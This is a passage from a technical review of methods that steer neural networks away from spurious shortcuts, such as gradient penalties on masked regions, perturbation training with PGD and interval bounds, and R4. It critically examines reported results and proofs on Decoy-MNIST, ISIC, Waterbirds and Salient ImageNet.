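Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the penalty are about equally large. For ten equally likely digits, the prediction error starts at about ln 10 = 2.3 per image. With a λ₁ of 1,000, the penalty is about that large when masked sensitivity is about 0.05, since 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest where the two terms were similar, and a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the penalty so outweighed the prediction error that the network did no better than guessing.

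### The experiments of 2017

All the experiments used a small, fully connected network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

In the toy images, masking the corners moved the network only gradually from the corner rule to the top-middle rule, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of the two. Completing the change took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included some annotated images.

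On the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST, masking the grey squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

The third test, Iris-Cancer, used tabular data instead of images. Each of its 100 rows joined four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements from a breast tumour, with the flower species matching the tumour class. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92% but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. After training with those four columns masked, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

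Masks also affected how much data the network needed. In the toy images, masking everything except the corners brought accuracy to 95% with fewer than 100 examples, while plain training needed almost 10,000. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until there were enough examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule, that three pixels must differ, is harder to learn because four colours allow 24 ways for three pixels to differ but only four ways for the corners to match.

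These are clear successes on easy problems. In each dataset, the mask covers the whole shortcut, and the network can learn the remaining rule well.

### When nobody has drawn a mask

Ross and colleagues also devised a way to find alternative rules without annotations, which they call find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network with no mask.
2. In each training image, mask the inputs whose slopes are at least some fraction, often 67%, of the largest slope.
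3. Train a new network with the gradient penalty on those inputs.
4. Add the new network's steepest inputs to the mask and repeat.

The series ends when accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. An expert then chooses among the networks.

In the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing, as expected, because there were only two rules to find. On Decoy-MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, because the first network's largest gradients had been on the grey squares. But by the last round, some networks had begun to use the squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable between rounds.

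The procedure fails when one network uses several features at once. Ross gives an example with two inputs, in which one class has two positive values and the other has two negative values. Either input alone is enough. But the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary with similar slopes for both inputs, so step 2 masks everything and leaves no alternative to find. The remedy is to train the networks at the same time and penalise the squared cosine between their gradients v and w:

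(v · w)² / (‖v‖² ‖w‖²)

The penalty is 1 when both networks have the gradient (1, 1) and 0 when their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With this penalty, each of the two networks learned a different boundary. Neither version of the procedure identifies the intended rule, so a person has to judge the finished networks instead of drawing masks.

### A test on a million photographs

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* tried a gradient penalty on a much larger scale. The aim of core risk minimisation is a low prediction error even when noise covers everything outside the core. With ε for random noise and ℓ for the prediction error, training minimises the average of

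ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

Averaging over all possible noise is impractical, so the researchers tried two substitutes. The first adds a single random draw of noise to each image. Networks trained only on noisy images did worse on clean ones, so the researchers left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. The second applies the penalty ‖m ⊙ ∇ℓ‖² to clean images. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 1,054,221 photographs, four times for each method.

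| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.4% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.0 | 12.1% ± 1.8 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% ± 0.1 | 54.4% ± 1.7 | 12.4% ± 2.4 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% ± 0.7 | 59.2% ± 6.4 | 11.5% ± 5.7 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Both | 75.0% ± 0.2 | 63.9% ± 2.9 | 9.0% ± 3.0 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

The gradient penalty alone raised RCS by 0.009, far less than the spread between runs, and core accuracy by 2.35 points, only slightly more than the spread. The form of the penalty may partly explain these small gains, because the gradient of the prediction error is close to zero on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

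Combining the gradient penalty with noise gave the only clear improvement in RCS. The penalty appears to improve on noise alone, since core accuracy was 4.6 points higher with both, but the runs with noise alone varied by 6.4 points.

The training noise also closely resembles the noise used to measure core accuracy, since both are Gaussian and fall outside the core. The networks may have learned to classify images with noisy backgrounds while still relying on clean ones, especially as some batches had no noise. The fall in spurious accuracy doesn't rule this out. Because noise always fell outside the core during training, a network could have learned to discount whatever is noisy, including the core when the test put noise there. A different kind of change, such as swapping the backgrounds, would better show whether the networks still rely on them.

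### Penalising other attributions

The same scheme works with any differentiable attribution method. Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using masks on Decoy-MNIST and a version with clothing images, Decoy-FashionMNIST. Four penalise attributions inside the mask, one rewards attributions in the core, and one adds altered training images that counteract the shortcut.

| Training | Digits, test accuracy | Clothing, test accuracy |
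|---|---|---|
| Plain, on data without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Plain | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on GradCAM heatmaps | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Reward for GradCAM heatmaps in the core | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Altered training images | 98.9% | 87.7% |

Influence functions involve second derivatives, and Friedrich and colleagues found them slow and hard to train with. Contextual decomposition splits a network's output into the contributions of different parts of the input. The original penalty on input gradients did as well as any of the more elaborate methods and needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy.

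As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with arbitrary masks. The input-gradient penalty improved accuracy on the digits by only 3.3 points with these masks, compared with 19.9 with correct ones, so most of its benefit came from marking the decoy's location correctly. Contextual decomposition gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, which suggests that its success had little to do with the masks.

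The networks also overfit to the attribution method used in training. The table below gives WR for the digits, which is the share of the masked region that an attribution method marks as active. LIME hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.

| Training | WR by input gradient | WR by GradCAM | WR by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
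| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM heatmaps | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |

Each penalty nearly eliminated activity in the kind of map it penalized and roughly halved activity in most of the others. A score of zero from the method used in training therefore overstates the improvement. The drop in the other maps is better evidence that the network changed.

On the ISIC skin lesions, the input-gradient penalty cut WR by input gradient from 33.2% to 16.6%, but none of the six methods raised test accuracy above the 88.4% of plain training. The penalty may still have worked, because ignoring the patches would not improve test accuracy if they predict the label as well in the test images as in training.

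Rao and colleagues changed both the attribution and the form of the penalty. Their Energy loss rewards a network for having a large share of its positive attribution in the core, which they define as a box around the object. Shrinking every attribution equally leaves this share unchanged, so a network can't improve it that way. In their comparison on two collections of everyday photographs, this loss gave a better trade-off between core share and classification performance than a scale-free version of the 2017 penalty.

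They also tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matched the type of bird. With boxes on just 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, a real gain but only about 6 points above chance. Guidance also helped when they reversed the task, treating the background as core and masking the bird, with worst-group accuracy rising from 56.6% to 62.8%. These results come from B-cos networks, whose design makes their attributions easier to read than those of ordinary networks.

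### Penalising sensitivity without masks

A mask can't isolate a shortcut that has no region of its own, such as the colour of a digit. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, apply the penalty to a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. Their method, SITAR, trains an encoder (a β-VAE) to summarise each image as a short list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, with each number ideally capturing one property, such as colour or slant. It then measures the correlation vⱼ between each number and the label, ignoring the sign, and adds random noise in proportion:

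z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α vⱼ eⱼ

Here eⱼ is standard Gaussian noise and α sets its overall strength. The classifier must predict the label from the noisy list and give nearly the same output as for the clean one.

For a linear output f = Σ wⱼ zⱼ, the noise changes the output by α Σ vⱼ wⱼ eⱼ. The average square of this change is

α² Σ vⱼ² wⱼ²

This penalises squared slopes, weighting each by vⱼ² instead of using a mask. For the same slope, an input with a correlation of 0.72 gets 13 times the penalty of one with 0.2. Pal and colleagues prove a general version for small amounts of noise, in which a second term penalises curvature.

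The main controlled test of SITAR used digits in two classes, with a colour that matched the label in 90% of the training images. When the link between colour and label was reversed at test time, plain training scored 27.3% and SITAR scored 71.5%. When colour matched the label in every training image, the scores were 0% and 70.3%. When colour carried no information, SITAR scored about four points lower than plain training.

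SITAR needs neither masks nor shortcut labels, but it assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. The digit test guarantees this. The researchers gave a random quarter of the digits the wrong label, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 90%. The assumption could easily fail elsewhere, such as in ISIC, where fewer than half of the benign images have a patch and the patch's correlation with the label is therefore only about 0.30. A number that described the lesion well could correlate more strongly with the label, and SITAR would then suppress the lesion more than the patch.

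The method also depends on the encoder separating the shortcut from everything else. When every bird in the Waterbirds training set appeared on its matching background, worst-group accuracy was only 31%, compared with 24% for plain training. Pal and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of isolating a complex background.

### Penalising overlap with a second classifier

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) trains two networks together. One predicts the label, such as the breed of a dog, and the other predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the type of background. At each step, the method computes a GradCAM heatmap for each network and penalises the similarity between the heatmaps. This should teach the label network to rely on different parts of the image from the background network. The method requires a background label for every training image,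 but no masks.

The program treats the gradients inside each heatmap as fixed numbers, which avoids computing a gradient of a gradient. Training still took nearly twice as long as usual.

On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures whose backgrounds change at test time, worst-group accuracy averaged 66.3% over three runs, compared with 54.9% for plain training. The result depended heavily on the similarity measure. Two of the five measures gave higher accuracy than plain training, while the other three gave lower averages, from 38.0% to 54.1%.

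Part of eX2L's advantage over plain training probably comes from sampling every combination of label and background equally often, which plain training did not do. In early trials on Waterbirds, the best-scoring version reached 85.7% with equal sampling and 53.4% without it. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group, also used equal sampling, so it is a fairer comparison. eX2L beat it by 12 points on Spawrious but by only 1.5 on Waterbirds.

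Keeping the heatmaps apart also doesn't guarantee that the label network ignores the background. If the sky is enough to recognise a beach, the background network may rely only on the sky, and the label network can still use the sand.

### Three ways to satisfy the penalty

The gradient penalty discourages a model from using masked features but does not specify which features it should use instead. Suppose a core feature x, a masked patch s and an unmarked ruler r all equal 1 in every benign training image and −1 in every malignant one. The table compares four models.

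| Score z | Prediction error | Masked slope | Accuracy once s and r are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 0.049 | 3 | 50% |
| 3x | 0.049 | 0 | 100% |
| 3r | 0.049 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |

The penalty rules out the first model but not the other three. The second model uses the core feature, as intended. The third uses an unmarked shortcut and has the same loss as the second, including the weight decay term. Whether training produces the second or the third depends on which feature is easier to learn.

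Friedrich and colleagues may have seen this on ISIC. After they penalised the coloured patches, heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which they describe as a previously unknown shortcut. They count the discovery as a benefit because someone can now mask the corners too. But heatmaps alone can't establish whether the penalty increased the network's reliance on the corners or only revealed existing reliance; that requires a controlled comparison.

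The last model has become insensitive to everything. Its high prediction error should normally rule it out, but a network can become partly insensitive. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so they can't always reduce their response to a patch without also reducing their response to a lesion. In the extreme case, a model uses a single weight w for both, with z = w(x + s). Under the 2017 loss with λ₁ = 1,000 and no weight decay, the best w is about 0.06. The masked slope is then tiny, and the model is only 53% confident in its prediction for any training image. It still classifies every training image correctly while giving the patch exactly as much weight as the lesion.

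The masked-to-core ratio would flag this model, because the ratio stays at 1 however small w becomes. It would miss the model that uses the ruler, whose masked slope is zero and whose unmasked slope is 3. Accuracy on held-out images from the same source would also miss that model, because the ruler still predicts the label in them. Only a test that changes the ruler would reveal the problem, and someone would have to suspect the ruler to think of running it.

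All of this assumes that a small masked slope at the training images stops a network from using the patch. That is not guaranteed, as saturated functions such as tanh(10s) show. Rewarding attention to the core doesn't solve the problem either. In the clothing experiment, the network rewarded for core heatmaps scored 58.2%, no better than plain training, because the reward didn't discourage it from also using the decoy.

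## Training against perturbations of the masked features

Heo and colleagues trained a small network that satisfied the gradient penalty at every training point but still relied on the masked feature. Instead of using the penalty, they then tried altering the masked features during training and still requiring the right answer.

### Flat at the training points, curved between them

Heo and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a core feature on the horizontal axis and a masked feature on the vertical axis. A network that ignored the masked feature would separate the classes with vertical lines. They trained a three-layer network with the gradient penalty and no weight decay. The boundary ran almost vertically at every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved between points, so the predicted class still depended on the masked feature. Strong weight decay straightened the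 boundary. Training against perturbations gave nearly vertical lines without weight decay.

A ReLU network can have zero slope in a masked feature at every training point and still depend on that feature elsewhere. Suppose the masked feature s never exceeds 0.4 in training and the network computes f = x + 5 ReLU(s − 0.5). The ReLU unit is off at every training point, so the masked slope is zero there, but setting s to 1 adds 2.5 to the output. Weight decay reduces this effect by shrinking the coefficient 5. Heo and colleagues also analyse two-layer ReLU networks whose masked slopes are exactly zero at the training points, and conclude that the output's variation grows with the squared size of the weights. Their proof gives only an upper limit, so small weights guarantee little variation, but the variation can also be small when the weights are large.

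However, weight decay also shrinks the network's response to core features, which Heo and colleagues call over-smoothing. They suspect this happened with the plant images, where heatmaps for the network trained with the gradient penalty highlighted only a small part of each leaf.

Weight decay may also account for some of the improvement that papers attribute to masks. Ghitu and colleagues varied the two separately on the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST. For both the gradient penalty and one of the perturbation methods, accuracy fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks. Masks can't always be irrelevant, though, since Friedrich and colleagues found that arbitrary masks gave the gradient penalty only a sixth of the improvement that correct ones did.

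### Two theorems about smoothness

Heo and colleagues support the argument with two theorems about Gaussian processes, which fit functions by starting from a probability distribution over smooth functions and updating it with data. A length scale θ sets how far an input must move before the function can change much, so a large θ means a very smooth function.

The simplest case has one training point, at x = 0 and s = 0, with a label of 1 and a required masked slope of zero. If the functions average zero before any data arrive, the fitted function along the masked feature is

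f(0, s) = exp(−s² / 2θ²)

This is flat at s = 0, as required. But moving s to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.14 when θ = 1, and only to 0.98 when θ = 10.

Theorem 1 covers any number of training points, each with a masked slope of zero. It assumes two inputs, a standard smooth kernel (the squared exponential) and a Gamma distribution over 1/θ² for each input. With r for the average value of 1/θ², shifting the masked feature by δ changes the function by at least

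2δr × Θ(x²s⁶ + δx²s⁵)

where Θ means "proportional to, up to constants". The way to make this small is to make r small, which means a very smooth function. A separate length scale for the masked feature would avoid smoothing the core feature as well, but neural networks have no such setting for each input.

The formula can't hold everywhere. Its proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point. Far from the data, the fitted function returns to zero while s⁶ keeps growing, and if every label is zero, the function doesn't vary. The theorem supports the claim that smoothness limits variation between training points better than it supports the claim that every penalised model must vary by some minimum amount.

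Theorem 2 concerns the same kind of function after robust training, which aims for a low loss on altered inputs as well as the original ones. Let C be the greatest distance, measured along the masked feature, from any possible input to the nearest one with a loss below a small threshold. Then

|f(x, s + δ) − f(x, s)| ≤ 2 C r δ_max f_max

where δ_max is the greatest distance along the masked feature from any input to a training point, and f_max is the function's largest value. Halving C halves the bound without making the function any smoother. At C = 0 the bound is zero, which is slightly too strong, because inputs with a low loss can still have slightly different outputs. The theorem also takes C as given, so whether a training method can make C small is a separate, practical question.

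### Three ways to train on altered inputs

For an image x with label y, the ideal training loss would be

ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

where ℓ is the prediction error, α is a weight, and the maximum covers every ε that moves each masked input by at most κ. The second term is the error under the most damaging change to the masked region. Finding that change exactly is impractical, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

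The simplest method, Avg-Ex, replaces the maximum with the average error over random draws of noise. It is essentially the same as the noise training in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*.

PGD-Ex searches for the change to the masked inputs that most increases the error. It computes how the error depends on each masked input, moves each one a small step in the direction that increases the error, and brings any that have moved further than κ back within that limit. After seven rounds, the network trains on the result. The search can miss the worst case. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where 200 rounds from each of 10 random starts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made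 the network classify it as a two.

IBP-Ex avoids searching. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain every possible output. Take a single neuron with two masked inputs, s and t, and a core input x:

h = ReLU(2s − t + x)

Suppose s = t = 0.5, x = 0.3 and κ = 0.4. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pass the centre of the input range through the weights as usual: 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.
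2. Pass the radius through the absolute values of the weights: 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.2. The core input adds nothing because it doesn't move.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the range, 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. The neuron's output must lie between 0 and 2.

Each later layer computes its ranges from those of the layer before it, ending with a range for each class score. IBP-Ex then computes the prediction error using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. For example, if the correct class scores between 1 and 3 and the only other class scores between 0 and 2, IBP-Ex uses scores of 1 and 2, as if the network had misclassified the input. Once the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score, no permitted change to the masked region can alter the prediction.

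Interval propagation often gives ranges that are too wide. If two neurons both compute ReLU(s) and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. But for s between 0.1 and 0.9, interval propagation gives a range of −0.8 to 0.8, because it treats the neurons as independent. This excess width can build up from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training so that the ranges become tight, provided that κ starts at zero and rises gradually. Depth is still a problem, however. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that the best architectures were wide and only moderately deep, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they also used it on larger ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent state-of-the-art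 methods for training with such guarantees build on interval propagation.

Heo and colleagues also added the gradient penalty to the PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex losses. On ISIC, training with the penalty alone took 2.3 times as long as plain training, compared with 2.2 times for IBP-Ex and 4.9 times for PGD-Ex. Adding the penalty increased these to 3.5 times for IBP-Ex and 7 times for PGD-Ex.

### When there are many masked features

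Proposition 1 describes a weakness of Avg-Ex. A linear model has to predict a number y from D masked inputs, each exactly equal to y, and one core input, which equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. During training, Avg-Ex adds noise with variance 1 to every masked input. The model now has D + 1 noisy measurements of y, and the best way to combine independent measurements is to weight each by one over its variance. That gives each masked input a weight of 1 and the core input a weight of K, before dividing by the total:

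masked weight = 1 / (D + K), for each masked input

core weight = K / (D + K)

When K = 4, the core weight is 0.8 with one masked input and 0.2 with 16. A 28 by 28 colour image has 2,352 values, so a decoy filling half of it has 1,176. The core weight would then be 0.003, and the output would depend almost entirely on the decoy. The masked sensitivity would be only 0.03, because this dependence is spread over so many inputs, but the masked-to-core ratio would be 8.6.

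Heo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that robust training in general struggles when there are many masked features, and that a gradient penalty can compensate. The proposition doesn't fully support this. Its proof fixes the noise variance at 1. With a variance of σ², the core weight would be K/(K + D/σ²), so stronger noise could offset a larger D. For a linear model with squared error, Avg-Ex also has exactly the same effect as a gradient penalty with weight σ², so under a penalty of any fixed strength, the core weight still shrinks as D grows.

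Training on the true worst case would not have this weakness in the linear example. If the masked weights add up to W, the most damaging change moves every masked input by κ in the same direction and shifts the output by κW, however many inputs share that weight. Random noise mostly cancels out and typically shifts the output by σW/√D. With D = 1,176 masked inputs and σ = κ, that shift is about 34 times smaller than the worst case. The proposition therefore shows that random noise approximates the worst case poorly. In real networks, PGD-Ex's search may miss the worst change, and the ranges IBP-Ex calculates may be too wide to be useful.

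### Results on four datasets

The table shows worst-group accuracy for three datasets, with the standard deviation over three runs. For the fourth dataset, it shows relative core sensitivity (RCS), where a higher score means the model relies more on the core features.

| Training | Half-image Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC | Salient ImageNet, RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.5% ± 5.4 | 54.8% ± 1.3 | 55.9% ± 2.3 | 0.479 |
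| Gradient penalty | 46.2% ± 1.1 | 68.2% ± 1.4 | 60.2% ± 7.4 | 0.525 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% ± 1.4 | 64.5% ± 0.3 | 55.2% ± 6.6 | – |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% ± 0.3 | 78.5% ± 0.3 | 64.4% ± 4.3 | 0.587 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% ± 2.0 | 73.8% ± 1.7 | 64.2% ± 1.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8% ± 0.4 | 76.7% ± 2.8 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 0.650 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0% ± 0.6 | 80.1% ± 0.3 | 65.2% ± 1.8 | – |

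PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex clearly beat the gradient penalty on the plant dataset. Dembinsky and colleagues later found, similarly, that altering training images improved robustness more than penalising attributions. Heo and colleagues conclude that each combination did better than its parts on every dataset, but on the plant dataset PGD-Ex scored slightly higher alone than in combination. The advantage of combining PGD-Ex with the penalty was clearer in a test with heavy noise in the plant backgrounds, where the combination reached a worst-group accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 34.8% for the penalty alone and 22.0% for plain training.

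The increase to about 95% on Decoy-MNIST depended on penalising plain input gradients. When Heo and colleagues paired PGD-Ex with a penalty on integrated gradients or contextual decomposition instead, worst-group accuracy rose only to 62% and 64%. In a small transformer, adding a penalty on attention maps made no clear difference.

The ISIC gains are harder to interpret. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on malignant images from 79.6% to 63.2%. Neither group contains patches, so the average of the two accuracies measures how well a network distinguishes benign from malignant lesions when it can't rely on patches. That average was 68% for plain training, 65% with the gradient penalty, and 70% for the best combination. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore came from classifying more lesions as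 benign. This could have happened because the network stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, or only because its decision threshold moved.

A more direct test was to cover the patch in benign images with its own average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% after IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after IBP-Ex with the penalty, so these networks apparently still relied partly on the patch. Heo and colleagues consider IBP-Ex more robust than PGD-Ex, but the standard deviations with the patch covered were about 17 points for each, too large to rank them with confidence. They don't report this test for plain training or the gradient penalty alone.

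### Comparing these results with other papers

The half-image decoy makes Decoy-MNIST scores much lower here than in papers that use the corner patch. The gradient penalty, for example, averaged 72.5%, compared with 98.8% in Friedrich and colleagues' paper.

The advantage of combining methods also depends on the decoy. Ghitu and colleagues repeated three of the methods with a corner patch and obtained worst-group accuracies of 85.4% for the gradient penalty, 83.7% for IBP-Ex and 88.1% for the two together. The gain from combining them was about 3 points, less than the spread between runs of the penalty alone, compared with more than 47 points on the half-image version. This fits the idea that combining methods matters most when the masked region is large, although the two versions also differ in how the decoy behaves at test time.

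Tuning also affects the results. On the half-image version, Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images with misleading decoys, like those in the test. Someone who didn't know the shortcut in their data wouldn't have such images. In a separate trial of six penalty strengths, the highest worst-group accuracy with the gradient penalty alone was 36.2%, so the 46.2% in the table probably also depended on tuning the weight decay.

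The Salient ImageNet results come from only six classes: rhinoceros beetle, dowitcher, Alaskan tundra wolf, dragonfly, gorilla and snoek. The subset has around 600 images, a quarter of them for testing, so a single test image changes accuracy by about 0.7 points. Heo and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. They also started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports RCS for networks that choose among many more classes. Plain training gave an RCS of 0.479 in the six-class study and 0.624 in the other, but this doesn't mean that the six-class network relied less on core features. Comparisons within the subset are safer. The gradient penalty raised RCS but cut accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while PGD-Ex with the penalty raised RCS further and kept accuracy at 94.6%. Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the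 earlier paper, found that the penalty raised RCS by a similar amount in a six-class network, from 0.485 to 0.516.

### Two networks with opposite sensitivities

Heo and colleagues measured masked sensitivity (s₁) and the masked-to-core ratio (s₂) on the training images to find out why combining methods helped so much on half-image Decoy-MNIST.

| Training | s₁ | s₂ | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
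| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |
| Both | Low (no figure given) | Low (no figure given) | 95.0% |

The two networks had nearly equal worst-group accuracies, but the network with the gradient penalty looks about 2,900 times better by masked sensitivity, while the IBP-Ex network looks five times better by the ratio.

Dividing s₁ by s₂ gives a rough estimate of core sensitivity, which is about 0.009 for the gradient penalty and 134 for IBP-Ex. Heo and colleagues infer that the penalty suppressed the response to the decoy but over-smoothed the network, which also shrank its response to the digit. IBP-Ex preserved the response to the digit but left too much response to the decoy, probably because the masked region was so large. If this is right, the two methods would correct each other's weaknesses.

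The IBP-Ex figures fit this account. Changing 1,176 masked values by 0.5 each is a step of length 17. With a masked sensitivity of 6.7, that step could change the output by as much as 115 if the slope stayed constant. A misleading decoy can therefore still have a large effect on the output of a network with a ratio of 0.05.

For the network with the gradient penalty, the same step would move the output by at most 0.04. If its slopes stayed that small, the decoy would have little effect, and the network's errors would have to come mainly from poor recognition of the digits, as over-smoothing would suggest. But the slopes might be much steeper away from the training images, as in the two-dimensional example, and the decoy could then still be causing errors. Testing the network on digits beside a neutral decoy would help distinguish these explanations, but Heo and colleagues don't report such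 a test.

Researchers should therefore report the absolute value and the ratio together. They should also name the output they differentiate, which Heo and colleagues don't do for these figures. If that output was a probability, for example, the penalised network's small slopes might reflect confident predictions instead of over-smoothing.

A counterexample from one dataset is enough to show that neither number reliably ranks models by itself. The same dataset is much weaker evidence that a network with low values of both will ignore the shortcut, because the results cover only one training method and one kind of decoy. The function x + d³/(d² + 0.0001) from the section on mathematics scores perfectly on both measures but still depends on the shortcut.

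## Bounding the gradient around each example, and the fragility ratio

The function x + d³/(d² + 0.0001) from the section on mathematics has a masked slope of zero at every training point, where d = 0, but the slope rises to 1.1 at d = 0.017. A penalty that covered a small range around each training point would detect the increase.

Ghitu and colleagues designed such a penalty and called it R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For an image x with label y, the training loss is

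ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where ℓ is the prediction error, λ is a weight, and the maximum covers every change ξ smaller than ε. Because of the mask, only masked inputs move and only masked slopes count. If ε were zero, this would be the 2017 gradient penalty without the square.

The penalty depends heavily on the size of ε. For f = tanh(10s) at s = 1, the largest slope within a range of 0.5 is only 0.002, so the penalty would be very small even though s decides the class. Within a range of 1, the largest slope is 10.

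### Three ways to estimate the largest slope

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. A network from the previous section, f = x + 5 ReLU(s − 0.5), shows how they differ. Suppose s = 0.4 and ε = 0.2. The masked slope is 0 at the training point but 5 once s passes 0.5, so the exact maximum is 5.

*Rand-R4* draws k random changes to the masked inputs and keeps the largest result. In this example, a quarter of the draws land above 0.5, on the steep part. With more masked inputs, random draws are much less likely to reach it. If s were the average of 16 pixels, each varying independently by up to 0.2, fewer than one draw in 3,000 would raise the average by the 0.1 needed, although brightening all the pixels together would do it easily.

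*Adv-R4* searches for the worst case in k steps, much as PGD-Ex does, but it maximizes the change in the gradient instead of the prediction error. The search depends on how the gradient varies with the input. All the image networks in the paper use ReLU, so the gradients of their class scores are constant within each linear region and give the search no direction. The search could still work on a curved output, such as the loss or a probability, but the description of the method doesn't specify which output is used.

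*Cert-R4* uses interval propagation, which IBP-Ex applies to a network's outputs, to find a range for each slope. The technique comes from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), which set out to prove that no small change to an image could alter its gradient by more than a given amount. In the example, it has three steps:

1. Carry the range forward. If s lies between 0.2 and 0.6, then s − 0.5 lies between −0.3 and 0.1.
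2. Find the possible slopes of the ReLU unit. The slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. This range includes both, so the slope lies between 0 and 1.
3. Carry the slopes backward. Multiplying by the weight of 5 gives a masked slope between 0 and 5.

In a deeper network, step 3 repeats at each layer, and the ranges usually become wider than they need to be.

| Method | Error in the estimate | Cost per image, in forward and backward passes |
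|---|---|---|
| Rand-R4 | Too low | k |
| Adv-R4 | Too low | 2k |
| Cert-R4 | Too high | 2 |

According to an appendix, interval arithmetic takes up to four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, but Cert-R4 would still need the least computation of the three for most values of k. On large networks the ranges become too wide to be useful, so Ghitu and colleagues didn't use Cert-R4 on ResNet-18 or on BERT, a language model.

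Training that lowers an upper limit on the slope also limits the true slope, but training that lowers an underestimate could leave steep slopes in places the draws or the search missed.

### What the theory supports

The mean value bound, δε, requires the masked slopes to stay within δ throughout the range, which is a good reason to prefer R4 to a penalty at the training points alone.

Ghitu and colleagues reach a similar but weaker guarantee by a route that doesn't work in general. They expand the output as a Taylor series, which includes a term for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how fast the slopes change. They then state that a limit of δ on the gradient is trivially a limit of δ on the Hessian as well. The function

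g(s) = δ sin(ks) / k

is a counterexample. Its slope is δ cos(ks), which never exceeds δ, but its second derivative reaches δk. With δ = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the slope stays within 0.1 while changing at a rate of up to 100. For ReLU networks the Taylor argument has a different problem, because there is no second derivative at the kinks. The mean value bound covers both cases.

The mistake doesn't harm R4 itself, but it undermines the paper's main argument against combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues argue that the combination leaves out the Hessian term, δε²/2. The bound doesn't need that term. IBP-Ex also limits the scores a network can produce anywhere in the range, whichever derivatives cause a change.

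In a second argument, about linear models with k masked inputs, they derive a limit on the norm of the masked weights of √k τ/ε under IBP-Ex and τ under R4. For IBP-Ex, τ is the largest change in the output, while for R4 it is the largest masked slope, so the two formulas don't show that R4 is stricter. Dividing a change in output by the length of the step that caused it also gives a slope, and the √k appears only because the proof limits each weight separately.

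For example, if the masked weights are 0.3 and 0.4 and the step has length 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.05. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.5, which is the norm of the weights. So in a linear model, limiting the output change is equivalent to limiting the slope. Only experiments on real networks can show whether R4 has an advantage.

### Gradient size or gradient change

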